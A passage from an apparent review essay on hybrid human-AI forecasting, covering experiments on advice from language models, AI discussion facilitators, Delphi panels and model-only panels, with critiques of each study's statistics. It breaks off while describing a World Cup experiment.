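Seeing the machine's forecast as well as the charts improved the average score by only 0.012 standard deviations. The adjustment tools also made little difference, as people rarely used them. Better forecasters gained more. On questions with charts, skilled forecasters who saw the machine's forecast scored −0.618, against −0.545 in the control group (lower is better). Benjamin and colleagues conclude that people need enough expertise to know when and how to use a model. They cite an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Quantifying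 machine influence over human forecasters* (Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020), which starts from evidence that people often mistrust machine forecasts.

The effects on the crowd's combined forecast were also modest. People who could see machine forecasts produced combined forecasts with a 6% better Brier score than people who could not. Adding the machine forecasts to the combination improved it by 2% to 3%. Neither gain was statistically significant, so the difference between them is weak evidence that showing a forecast works better than pooling it. If the researchers measured the pooling gain on people who had already seen the machine forecasts, those people's forecasts already included some of the machine's information.

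The team's best combined forecast scored 0.3065 on Brier's original scale of 0 to 2, and the control group's best scored 0.3398. Benjamin and colleagues attributed about 0.010 of this 0.033 gap to a better way of weighting human forecasts, which would have worked on the control group alone. Another 0.022 came from adding the team's forecasters to the control group's, and only about 0.001 from including the machine forecasts in the combination. The 0.022 may include some benefit from seeing machine forecasts, but adding the team's forecasters also doubled the number of people, from 538 to 1,085.

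Machine forecasts were more useful when few people had answered a question. The best combination counted a trend model as eight forecasters of average skill, so the model would get a quarter of the weight if 24 such people had answered and two-thirds if only four had. When the researchers randomly deleted human forecasts, the combination that included models deteriorated less. The models also did badly on different questions from the people. Across questions, the correlation between the scores of the best model and the best human combination was only 0.3. A language model that reads the same news as the panel might do badly on more of the same questions.

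### Talking with a language model

A language model can explain its forecast and answer objections, whereas a trend model offers only a number. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, tested advice from language models in November 2023 with 991 people recruited online. Everyone forecast six quantities, each for December or the end of the year. One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to reason like a superforecaster by starting from similar past cases and weighing the evidence on each side. Another group used the same model, instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had DaVinci-003, a much weaker model instructed not to forecast.

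People with the good assistant had 24% less error than the control group, and people with the biased assistant had 28% less. The difference between these two groups was not significant. In the table, people's errors are in units of the control group's standard deviation on each question. The last two columns show how far each assistant's forecast was from the truth when the researchers asked the assistant directly.

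| Question | Control | Good assistant | Biased assistant | Good assistant's own forecast | Biased assistant's own forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones Transportation Average | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 | −6% | +13% |
| Sea arrivals of migrants in Europe | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 | +20% | +471% |
| Bitcoin network's computing power | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 | −49% | +57% |
| Commercial flights in operation | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 | −4% | +46% |
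| AI papers posted to a research archive | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 | −55% | +322% |
| Roubles per US dollar | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 | −15% | +70% |
| Average of all six | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 | | |
| Average without the Bitcoin question | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 | | |

The Bitcoin question distorts the comparison between the assistants. Its answer is a very large number in an unfamiliar unit, and many people seem to have forecast the price of a bitcoin instead. The median forecast in the biased assistant's group was five orders of magnitude higher, which made it far more accurate. Without this question, the good assistant reduced error by 41% and the biased one by 29%. The researchers decided to drop the question after seeing the data, so this result is exploratory.

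Oddly, an assistant whose own forecasts were up to 471% too high made people more accurate. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that talking through the numbers may itself have helped people think. Xu and colleagues point out that the experiment does not isolate the mechanism. A simpler explanation is that people learned from the assistants roughly how large the answer was. If some people in the control group guessed hundreds of flights when the answer was in the thousands, a forecast that was 46% too high would be much closer than theirs. People forecasting the chance of a rate cut already know that the answer lies between 0% and 100%, so they would gain less from this kind of help.

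The experiment also does not show how the assistants compare with no AI at all. The researchers gave the control group a weak model so that everyone would spend similar effort on the questions, but that model may have helped or harmed people. No group's result pooled the model's own forecast with people's forecasts, so the experiment cannot show whether an hour of conversation with GPT-4 Turbo would produce better forecasts than averaging its forecast with a person's.

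### What happens to the crowd

Before collecting their data, Schoenegger and colleagues predicted that assistance would harm the crowd's combined forecast by making people's forecasts more alike. They tested this by scoring the median forecast on each question and averaging the scores, where lower is better.

| | Control | Good assistant | Biased assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six questions (planned test) | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
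| Without the Bitcoin question | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

In the planned test, the good assistant made no clear difference and the biased one helped. But the Bitcoin question accounted for about three-quarters of the control group's total error. Without it, the biased assistant nearly doubled the error and the good assistant's advantage was not significant. Schoenegger and colleagues conclude that they found no consistent harm to the crowd, and remain largely agnostic about the overall effect.

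With the Bitcoin question excluded, the biased assistant lowered people's average error from 0.67 to 0.47 but raised their median error. This can happen if an assistant improves the forecasts of people who would have guessed wildly and worsens those of people who would have been nearly right. An organiser who publishes the median forecast gains little from the improvement, because wild guesses have little effect on a median, but loses accuracy from the worsened forecasts.

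The test may also have missed the harm it was meant to detect. The paper describes the measure as the accuracy of the median forecast, but it also says the researchers took medians of the dependent variable, which was each person's error. Suppose five people forecast 60, 70, 100, 130 and 140, and the truth is 100. The median forecast is exactly right, but the median error is 30 because it ignores how errors on opposite sides cancel. If the figures are median errors, they cannot show whether assistance reduced that cancelling.

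On all six questions, errors varied less among people with either assistant than in the control group, which is indirect evidence that their errors became more alike. For the number of flights, the standard deviation was half the control group's with the good assistant and a tenth of it with the biased one. Some of this reduction must come from fewer wild guesses, which is an improvement. Measuring lost independence would require the correlation between the remaining errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes a single AI that many people consult in private as a new form of social influence.

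### Who benefits

In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, only skilled forecasters gained from machine forecasts, but Schoenegger and colleagues found no difference in gains between more and less skilled people. They measured skill only roughly, using three short probability questions and people's guesses about others' answers. Even so, a language model may help weaker forecasters more than a trend model does, because it can explain its forecast.

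Ming (2026) argues in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* that the way people use a model matters most. In her pilot study, 78 people worked in 26 teams of three, and each person entered their own forecasts. Twelve teams worked without AI, and 14 could use one of four language models. Each team forecast ten of 30 questions from the prediction market Polymarket that resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. Ming sorted the people who had used a model into three types by how they had worked with it. The scores are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so always forecasting 50% scores 25.

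| Forecaster | Number of people | Score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who adopted the model's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the model to check a prior guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 3.8 |
| The four models alone | | 4.6 to 7.1 |
| Polymarket price | | 3.5 |

The nine people who reasoned with the model came close to the market, averaging 3.8 against its slightly better 3.5, though Ming writes that they matched or beat it. They beat every model's own score, but the gap from the best models was small and the teams answered different sets of questions.

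The types are a greater problem, because Ming assigned them after the fact. People who reasoned well with a model may simply have been better forecasters, or have worked harder. Ming does not say whether whoever sorted the participants knew their scores. The group sizes of 24, nine and nine are all multiples of three, as they would be if everyone on a team received the same label. If so, the best result comes from three teams whose members discussed the questions, which is far less evidence than nine independent people would provide.

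The comparison between people assigned a model and people without one does not depend on the types. Weighted by the number of people in each of the three types, those with a model averaged about 13.6, against 14.7 for those without. Access to AI therefore helped little on average, although every model alone scored 7.1 or better. Even the people who supposedly adopted the model's answer did worse than the weakest model, so they cannot all have copied it faithfully.

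The nine who checked a prior guess did worse than they would have by answering 50% every time. Ming's notes suggest that they used the model to support their own reasoning instead of challenging it. Someone who has decided that a rate cut is likely and asks the model for supporting reasons may become more confident without learning anything about whether the guess is right. With nine people and a 95% interval from 20.6 to 42.7, the size of the effect is very uncertain, but asking a model for the case against a forecast is an easy precaution.

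Training may also help people use a model well. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, randomly chosen forecasters on the team took a half-hour course on probability, how the models worked and how far to trust them, while the others read popular articles about forecasting. Afterwards, the trained forecasters were about half a standard deviation more accurate. The course taught both general forecasting and the use of models, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

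### How far people move

None of these experiments reports a weight of advice for language model forecasts. Evidence from other tasks suggests that people don't discount advice just because it comes from a machine. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found in six experiments that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, found that this preference was stronger for harder tasks. But Benjamin and colleagues cite many studies in which people preferred human advice, especially after seeing an algorithm make a mistake.

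*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* measured the weights directly. In its online game, 69 participants on a university course played city managers who forecast quantities such as the number of applications for a grant. They made a forecast, saw a recommendation and then made a final forecast. The recommendation supposedly came from a company's AI, a personal AI or a human expert, but the researchers had set all the numbers in advance.

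| Supposed source | Weight fitted to all rounds together | 95% interval | Average weight of advice per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's AI | 0.65 | 0.42 to 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.36 to 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.37 to 0.71 | 0.44 |

The sources rank in opposite orders on the two measures. Suppose a person moves 1 unit toward advice 10 units away on one question (a weight of 0.1) and 70 units toward advice 100 units away on another (a weight of 0.7). The average weight of advice is 0.4, but a single weight fitted to both moves is 0.69 because larger gaps count more in the fit. Weights from different experiments are therefore comparable only if the researchers calculated them the same way. The intervals also overlap heavily, and each source appeared with different tasks in a fixed order, so the results do not show that people trusted the company's AI more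 than a human expert.

Whether people move far enough toward the model's forecast depends on which measure is closer to their usual behaviour. In the earlier example with an error correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the model was 0.68. A person who always gave it 0.65 would have a squared error of 0.0545, close to the lowest possible. A weight of 0.38 would give an error of 0.0613, which is only slightly better than the model's 0.0625 alone and worse than the 0.0569 of an equal average.

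The better the model, the more accuracy people lose by giving its forecast a low weight. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems on that benchmark are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Most panels are much less accurate than superforecasters, so a panel member who keeps 60% of the weight on their own forecast would usually be giving more weight to the less accurate one.

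In the city manager game, people's average error fell by between 34% and 41% in each of the three parts. In the last part, participants saw recommendations from both AIs at once. In the rounds with ordinary advice, their final forecasts missed by 30.3 on average, while a simple average of the two recommendations would have missed by 25.0. Participants kept some weight on their own first forecasts, which were often further off. The researchers chose how accurate the recommendations were, so a worse adviser could reverse this result.

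In some rounds, participants could see the personal AI's recommendation only if they typed a code in time. They obtained it in 51% of rounds with a four-character code and in 25% with a ten-character code. Twenty of the 69 participants never obtained it in these rounds, and three always did. Organisers who give a panel optional access to a model's forecasts, and intend to pool them with the panel's, should therefore record who looked.

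### Time pressure and several AIs at once

People with little time have less chance to check advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, and to do so again two weeks later with an AI's estimates shown. Half the images in each session had a time limit. Like forecasters, the experts gave a number between 0% and 100%, but the images they were judging already contained the answer.

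The experts were more accurate with the AI. The AI's estimate had nearly as much influence on their final estimates as their own earlier estimates did, and more influence under time pressure. In about 7% of the AI-assisted cases, an expert who had first been on the correct side of a 25% threshold moved to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate was. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

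The design probably overstates the AI's influence. The experts had two weeks to forget their first estimates, and no group repeated the task without AI. An expert who ignored the AI would still have given a somewhat different second estimate, which would tend to agree with the AI whenever both were close to the truth. Hurried first estimates are noisier, so this effect could make the AI seem more influential under time pressure. Some of the reversals may also be random variation around the threshold.

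A person can also consult several AIs. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested panels of one, three and five AIs. Participants used personal profiles to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, would reoffend within two years, or would want a second date. The data were old, so the researchers already knew the outcomes. The AIs were simple statistical models with accuracies of 70%, and a language model wrote their explanations. Participants first answered alone and were right 64% of the time.

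Participants made better decisions with three AIs than with one on the income and dating tasks. For income, average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7%. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task. Agreement among the AIs had a larger effect than their number. The table covers cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the majority answer of a three-AI panel.

| Task | Switched when the AIs were right: unanimous | Switched when the AIs were right: split | Switched when the AIs were wrong: unanimous | Switched when the AIs were wrong: split |
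|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 79% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 58% | 25% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 68% | 35% |

A single dissenting AI made people much less likely to switch. Following a unanimous panel more often is generally sensible, because several AIs that agree are more likely to be right. But people could hardly tell when a unanimous panel was wrong. On the reoffending and dating tasks, they switched to its wrong answers at least as often as to its right ones.

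When language models agree, they may all be making the same mistake, as in the news headline experiment. Showing panel members the sources behind each model's forecast would help them notice when several models relied on the same article.

### Forecasting before the advice appears

Advice also influences people more when they see it before other information. In an experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), participants made estimates using background information and were also shown a number meant to act as an anchor. Their estimates were typically about half as far from the anchor as the truth was when the number came before the background, and about two-thirds as far when it came after, so the later anchor had less influence. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of online product reviews influenced people most when they came first, and much less once people had read the reviews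 themselves. A panel that has done its own research on interest rates before seeing the model's 90% forecast should therefore be less prone to anchoring.

Writing down a forecast can also make people defend it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 cases in which a person's first answer to a reasoning problem differed from an AI's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 42%, even after the analysis controlled for whether the person and the AI were right. The sample was small, with 27 people. The same reluctance to switch may explain why the advice format did worse than the hybrid confirmation tree in the comparison by Berger and colleagues.

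This is a drawback if the person's revised forecast is the final product, but it matters less if the organisers pool the first forecast with the model's. But people need a reason to take the first forecast seriously, since they know they will get another try. The city manager game gave a quarter of each round's points to the first forecast and the rest to the final one.

Keeping the first forecast also lets organisers check, over enough resolved questions, whether the revised forecasts score better than plain averages of the first forecasts and the model's. The silicon crowd study made this comparison with language models that received the human median as advice, and the averages scored better. None of the experiments described here reports the same comparison for people forecasting real events with a language model's help.

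## Groups of people and AI in discussion

In the advice format, each person consults the model alone. In a group discussion, everyone sees the AI's message at once, so a single useful fact or mistake can affect several forecasts. Members can also challenge the message in front of each other. Researchers have used AI to supply facts, carry arguments between groups, argue for an answer, manage the conversation and rate questions as a member of a panel. Only the sports studies measure forecast accuracy on real events. The others measure whether groups find a known answer, argue well or reach agreement.

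### Supplying facts

The baseball study by Schumann and colleagues ran on five game days in August, with 24 to 32 fans each day. On every question, half the groups had the web-search agent and half did not, and the groups swapped conditions for the next question. Groups with and without the agent therefore forecast every game, and the comparison does not depend on which games were hard or which groups knew most about baseball.

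The language model behind the agent judges how urgently a group needs information by looking for a factual question the group can't settle, a claim that conflicts with known evidence, or a gap that a fact would fill. A direct question to the agent counts as urgent. A timing rule weighs the urgency against how much conversation has passed since the agent last posted. While the agent waits, it may keep searching for facts from different angles and store them for its next message.

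One group doubted the San Francisco Giants' pitching in a game against the Boston Red Sox. The agent reported that the Giants' starting pitcher had done well in recent games, and the group reduced its support for Boston, forecasting a win by one or two runs. Boston won by two. The agent's evidence favored the losing side, but it may have improved the forecast, because the scoring counted the margin as well as the winner.

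Each group's forecast was a number from −2 (one side by a wide margin) to +2 (the other side by a wide margin), and its error was the distance from the actual result on the same scale.

| Question | Change in error with the agent | 95% interval | Correct picks with the agent | Correct picks without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which team wins | −0.22 | −0.37 to −0.06 | 42 of 55 (76.4%) | 33 of 55 (60.0%) |
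| Total runs, above or below the bookmakers' line | +0.11 | −0.20 to +0.42 | 21 of 51 (41.2%) | 22 of 49 (44.9%) |

On winners, the agent cut the error by 25%. On run totals, it made no detectable difference.

The gain on winners is uncertain. If Schumann and colleagues split the 34 games evenly between the two kinds of question, the winner forecasts cover about 17 games. Several groups in each condition forecast the same games, so a single upset affected all of them. The reported p-value of 0.050 for the rise from 60.0% to 76.4% matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test on the same counts gives about 0.10. When they analysed both kinds of question together, the effect on winners was the same size, but its interval ran from −0.47 to 0.02, which includes zero.

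By the bookmakers' odds, groups with the agent should have been right about 56.2% of the time and groups without it 55.1%. These figures seem to refer to the teams the groups picked. If so, the agent led groups to picks that were only about one point more likely to win. Most of the 16-point gap would then be luck, unless a few minutes of searching and chat uncovered information that the bookmakers had missed.

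Schumann and colleagues suggest that the agent failed on run totals because the fans knew too little and were mostly guessing. Another possible reason is that bookmakers choose a total that makes the two sides about equally likely, so no easily found fact settles the question. Some of the winner questions, by contrast, had a clear favourite.

The agent wrote 18% of the messages in its groups, but people still wrote as many messages per minute as they did without it. In a survey after the sessions, 77% of respondents thought their groups had forecast better with the agent, although the groups' run totals were no better with it.

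Three of the four authors work for Unanimous AI, which makes the chat platform. The experiment compared discussion with more information against discussion with less, and had no condition that pooled private forecasts. The same facts might have helped just as much if each fan had read them alone and a formula had averaged their forecasts.

### Carrying arguments between groups

In *Conversational Forecasting Across Large Human Groups*, Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues (2026) used the same platform to link several small discussions. They divided 25 to 30 basketball fans into five or six chat groups and put an AI agent in each. Each agent summarised its group's arguments for the other agents and posted the other groups' arguments in its own chat. Software chose arguments that the receiving group had not yet heard and that most challenged its current view. To limit early herding, a live chart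 first showed each person the level of support in their own group, and later the level among all the fans.

The fans had five minutes per game to predict which team would beat the spread, a handicap that bookmakers set to make the two sides about equally likely. Software worked out their forecast from the chat, as in the baseball study. Six of the 56 games were too close to call, and the groups were right on 31 of the other 50, or 62%. The 95% interval is about 47% to 75%.

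Every participant made a private pick before each discussion. The 43 people who forecast at least 12 games were right 52% of the time on average, and the linked groups did better than 36 of them. The groups therefore beat a typical member, but a simple majority vote might have done so too. If 27 people are each right 52% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right about 58% of the time. Fifty games are too few to distinguish 58% from 62%. Rosenberg and colleagues had the private picks but do not report how often the majority pick was right.

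They do report 68% accuracy on the 38 games left after they removed the quarter of games with the least conversation. They do not say that they chose this cut-off before seeing the results, and fans may talk more about games they understand better. They also compare the groups with the prediction market Polymarket, which they say picked 54.8% of the same 50 games correctly. No whole number of correct picks out of 50 gives that percentage, so the market figure probably covers fewer games. All the groups had the AI agents, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of carrying arguments between groups from the effect of talking at all. Three of the paper's four authors work for Unanimous AI.

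### Arguing for an answer

An AI can also argue for a particular answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 507 people and 100 questions about science and technology. Each question paired a true statement with a false one. In one pair, the statements were that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and that it funded research into them and then lost interest. People chose a statement, read a three-round debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides, and chose again.

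Some people then discussed the question for three to ten minutes with one to three others, while a coordinator encouraged everyone to take part. Others discussed it with two language models, each instructed to defend one of the statements. Afterwards, the researchers also grouped people who had read the same debate into threes and counted their votes as if no discussion had taken place.

| Format | Sample | Correct before the debate | Correct after reading it | Correct after discussion |
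|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged alone | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Discussed with other people | 127 people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussed with two models | 105 people | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Majority vote of three | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% | |

Reading the debate helped, but discussing it afterwards brought no measurable further improvement. The votes scored highest, but not by enough to show that voting is better than discussion. The voting rows count group decisions, while the discussion rows count individuals, and no one voted after the discussions. Chance variation is also large. People in the two discussion formats had done the same thing up to the end of the debate, yet one set had improved by 11 points and the other by 4.

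Discussion raised people's average confidence by about five points out of 100 in both formats, with no significant change in accuracy. The same thing happened to the Zurich students who saw each other's estimates.

People did worse when they heard only one side. Another 80 people questioned a single model that argued for one statement, which was sometimes true and sometimes false. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their confidence rose from 57 to 73. A panel that hears a model explain why a rate cut is 90% likely is in a similar position, although the model would normally have reached its view by weighing the evidence. Asking it or a second model to argue the opposing case as well is an easy safeguard.

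The rest of the result applies only partly to forecasting. A debater defending a true statement about the past can cite the event itself, such as the actual ban, but neither side can do that in a debate about next March. The participants also had no outside sources and knew little about the topics. They chose between two statements, so the experiment did not test whether debate helps people tell a 60% chance from an 80% one. Debate might still help a panel by bringing out evidence that members had overlooked.

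### Managing the conversation

An AI facilitator can try to improve how group members share what they know, without supplying facts or a verdict itself. Researchers usually test this with a *hidden profile* task, in which each member holds only part of the information and nobody can identify the best option from their own share. The central bank example in which the panel and the model each know one of two necessary facts has the same structure.

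In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates by text chat. Everyone saw four facts about each candidate, and each member also held two private facts. After new messages, GPT-5 rated from 0 to 100 how helpful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue for a neglected option. If the highest rating was above 70, GPT-5 wrote that message. If somebody had posted in the meantime, the software discarded the message and started again. GPT-5 was not told which candidate was best.

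Groups without the AI facilitator chose correctly in 15 of 46 cases (32.6%). The figure was 26 of 46 (56.5%) both when the AI wrote to the whole group and when it wrote to each member privately. On average, unassisted groups revealed 1.7 of the six private facts about the best candidate, and groups in which the AI wrote to everyone revealed 2.3, still less than half.

Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and facilitated groups were much more likely to vote unanimously. Part of the gain may therefore come from groups where two members would have been right anyway and facilitation only brought the third to agree with them. An organiser who publishes a panel's median would gain little from that change.

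In an earlier and larger experiment, *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) gave 281 groups of five a similar task, choosing a fictional city to host a sporting event. Some groups had GPT-4o as a facilitator, which posted every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it. Others had a human facilitator, a single written reminder to share information, or no help. The AI led groups to share more information, mainly by drawing in the least active members, but neither it nor the human facilitator significantly changed the final choice.

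The starting opinions may explain the difference. In the hiring task, the members' private facts pointed to three different candidates, so the group had a disagreement to resolve. In the city task, every member's facts favoured the same wrong city, and people who already agree have little reason to keep sharing information. This explanation is a guess, because the two experiments also differed in group size, model and timing of messages. If it is right, a facilitator would help more when panel members' forecasts start at 40%, 65% and 85% than when they all start at 70%.

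Both tasks favour discussion over pooling by design. A vote on first opinions would choose the wrong city every time, and no pooling formula could find the right one. In forecasting, the members' combined information seldom settles the question, and even a panel that shared everything would not know what the bank will do. A facilitator still has one advantage over a model that gives advice, because it can help without stating a probability that members might anchor on.

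### Thinking with an AI before the meeting

Groups could also use an AI to prepare for discussion. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, assigned 391 groups of three to discuss one of three disputed US policies, such as live facial recognition by the police. Beforehand, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot. The chatbot had instructions to stay neutral and help them state their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing without AI, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

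Discussions scored 0.31 standard deviations higher after the chatbot than after the video on an index of discussion quality that gives credit for reasons, respect for other views and attempts to find common ground. About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. Writing alone brought no clear improvement. The benefit appeared only in groups whose members had disagreed at the start. The language model that had guided the reflection also scored the discussions, although Li and colleagues found that its scores agreed well with those of a second model and with human checks on 108 messages.

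The timing of people's changes of mind matters more for forecasting. The table gives changes on a seven-point scale of support for the policy.

| Preparation | Average change while preparing | Average change over the whole session | Narrowing of the gap between a group's most distant members during discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated video | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| Writing alone | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
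| Chatbot | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

People changed their minds by about the same amount overall in all three conditions, but those who had used the chatbot made more of that change before they met the group. A forecasting panel that prepared this way could record each member's view after the reflection and before the meeting, giving the organisers better-considered first forecasts to pool. These forecasts would still count as independent if the chatbot gave no probability of its own.

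Members' opinions might be less independent in practice, since answering the same chatbot's questions may lead them to weigh the same considerations. Li and colleagues found no sign that the chatbot pushed opinions in a particular direction. But opinions converged most during the discussions that followed the chatbot's questions, which makes it more important to collect forecasts before people talk. The trial studied policy opinions, which have no correct answer, so it could not measure whether better discussion leads to better judgment.

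### Delphi panels

Mueller, Thoring and colleagues (2024), in *Crafting Future Scenarios with the Help of AI*, explored AI's role as a Delphi panellist by adding simulated experts to a completed panel. In 2021, 20 human experts had rated the likelihood of 23 scenarios about the future of office work, such as commuters holding meetings in self-driving cars, from −2 (very unlikely) to +2 (very likely). In 2023, the researchers had ChatGPT (GPT-4) rate the same scenarios in the roles of 20 different experts whose fields matched those of the human panel.

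The two panels' average ratings correlated at 0.64 and fell on the same side of neutral for 18 of the 23 scenarios. The simulated experts differed from the real ones in other ways.

| Measure | Human experts | Simulated experts |
|---|---|---|
| Typical spread of ratings on one scenario (standard deviation) | 1.13 | 0.47 |
| Average distance of a scenario's mean rating from neutral | 0.45 | 0.93 |
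| Number of "very unlikely" ratings | 41 | 1 |
| Average length of a comment | 12 words | 35 words |

The small spread is a problem for anyone who wants to add simulated experts to a real panel. Twenty of them come close to expressing one opinion, so adding them to a panel of 20 people would give a single model about half the weight. The facilitator's summary would also show the human experts a large bloc in firm agreement, which they might mistake for independent confirmation. Entering the model as one panellist avoids both problems.

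Simulating particular people did not work either. When Mueller and colleagues gave ChatGPT each expert's name and position, its ratings correlated at only 0.11 with that person's. They never showed the AI's ratings to the human experts, so they did not test how a panel would respond to them. The scenarios were also set 10 to 15 years ahead, so the ratings could not yet be scored against outcomes.

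*A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements* (Nello, 2026) examined the facilitator's role. Fifty clinicians, researchers and patient representatives were randomly split into two equal panels and rated 28 statements about RNA-based medicines. A statement passed if at least 75% of a panel agreed with it. For one panel, people rewrote the statements that failed. For the other, an AI system read the panellists' comments, searched a fixed library of documents and drafted new wording with citations, and two researchers checked the drafts before the second round.

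| Panel | Passed in round 1 | Passed in round 2 | Failed statements that then passed (net) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human revision | 20 of 28 (71.4%) | 26 of 28 (92.9%) | 6 of 8 |
| AI-assisted revision | 13 of 28 (46.4%) | 24 of 28 (85.7%) | 11 of 15 |

The panels rated identical statements differently before any revision, so the panel with AI-assisted revision evidently contained stricter judges. It gained more statements because more of its statements had failed at first. Under both kinds of revision, about three-quarters of the failed statements went on to pass. The researchers did not measure time or cost, so the trial gives no direct evidence that the AI saved work.

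Agreement is also a doubtful goal for forecasting, because a facilitator can often get it by making a statement vaguer. If a panel splits over "the bank will cut its rate by the end of March", nearly everyone may accept "the bank is likely to ease policy this year", which is much less useful. An AI could reasonably help a forecasting panel remove ambiguities before the first round, but the question should then stay fixed. The AI's work in the two Delphi studies did not lead to any forecast that could be scored.

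### Pooling and discussion side by side

No published trial appears to have compared pooling and discussion with the same people, the same model and the same questions. Studies such as *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) have made the comparison for panels without people. Among studies with people, Carro and colleagues come close with their reconstructed votes, but their task was not forecasting and no model contributed a judgment to the vote. Rosenberg and colleagues describe an earlier trial in which linked groups of 25 to 30 people chose players for a fantasy football contest. The groups' choices did significantly better than the most popular choices in a survey. This trial compared discussion with pooling on a forecasting task, but the AI only carried arguments between people, and the pool contained no model's forecast.

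A direct test could use the same people for both pooling and deliberation. Each panel member and the model would record a forecast, the group would discuss the question with the model, and the members would forecast again. Organisers could then compare the scores of the pooled first forecasts and the averaged revised forecasts on every question.

The main obstacle to comparing pooled and discussed forecasts is the number of questions needed. Suppose the two forecasts typically differ by 0.1 and each typically misses the outcome by 0.4. Their Brier scores on one question then differ by the gap between the forecasts multiplied by the sum of their errors, or typically about 0.08. Organisers would need about 500 unrelated questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true average difference of 0.01, and about 125 for a difference of 0.02. The larger of the two sports studies covered 56 games.

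## Panels made only of language models

Researchers who want to compare pooling with discussion have more control over language models than over people. They can change only the members of a panel, for example by replacing three different models with three copies of one, which is impossible with people. They can also erase a panel's memory and run it again. But repeating a question adds no new outcome, so the number of resolved questions still limits what these experiments can detect.

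### Sharing forecasts and reasons

In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm tested groups of three language models on 202 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament for AI forecasters, such as whether US jobless claims would exceed 220,000 in a given week. Each model made a forecast alone, then read the others' reasons and probabilities and forecast again. The group's forecast was the median both times. Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others consisted of three copies of one of these models. Schneider and Schramm also gave the models background facts drawn from comments on Metaculus, either the same facts for all three or different facts for each.

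| Group | Background facts | Log loss of first forecasts | Log loss after sharing | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Three different models | Different for each | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three copies of one model | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Three copies of one model | Different for each | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Sharing improved the forecasts of different models by about 4% but did not improve those of copies of the same model. Only one of the four results is statistically significant, and the researchers did not correct for running four tests. The simplest correction multiplies each p-value by four, which raises the significant result's p-value from 0.017 to 0.068.

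The evidence for a difference between groups of different models and groups of copies is somewhat stronger. When all members had the same facts, the change in log loss differed by 0.040 between the two kinds of group, which is about two and a half standard errors if the changes are unrelated. When members had different facts, the gap was only about one standard error.

Some of the gain may come from averaging, which a formula could do without discussion. Suppose three models forecast 20%, 30% and 70%, so the median is 30% and the mean is 40%. If each model moves halfway to the mean, the forecasts become 30%, 35% and 55%, and the median rises to 35%. Schneider and Schramm did not compare the revised median with the mean of the first forecasts. In the silicon crowd study, plain averages beat the models' revised forecasts.

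The experiment could not test whether discussion helps members combine private facts. The first forecasts of models that received the facts were not significantly better than those of models that received none, so members had little useful information to share.

### Discussing the World Cup

Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues had language models discuss their forecasts with each other, adapting the design they had used with human groups. Three small models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, forecast the winners of the 12 groups and 32 knockout matches of the 2026 football World Cup. The models could not search the web and were given only the names of the teams. Each model first forecast every event four times alone. Four chat groups, each with one copy of every model, then exchanged messages of a few words for up to ten rounds until they agreed on a winner and a probability.

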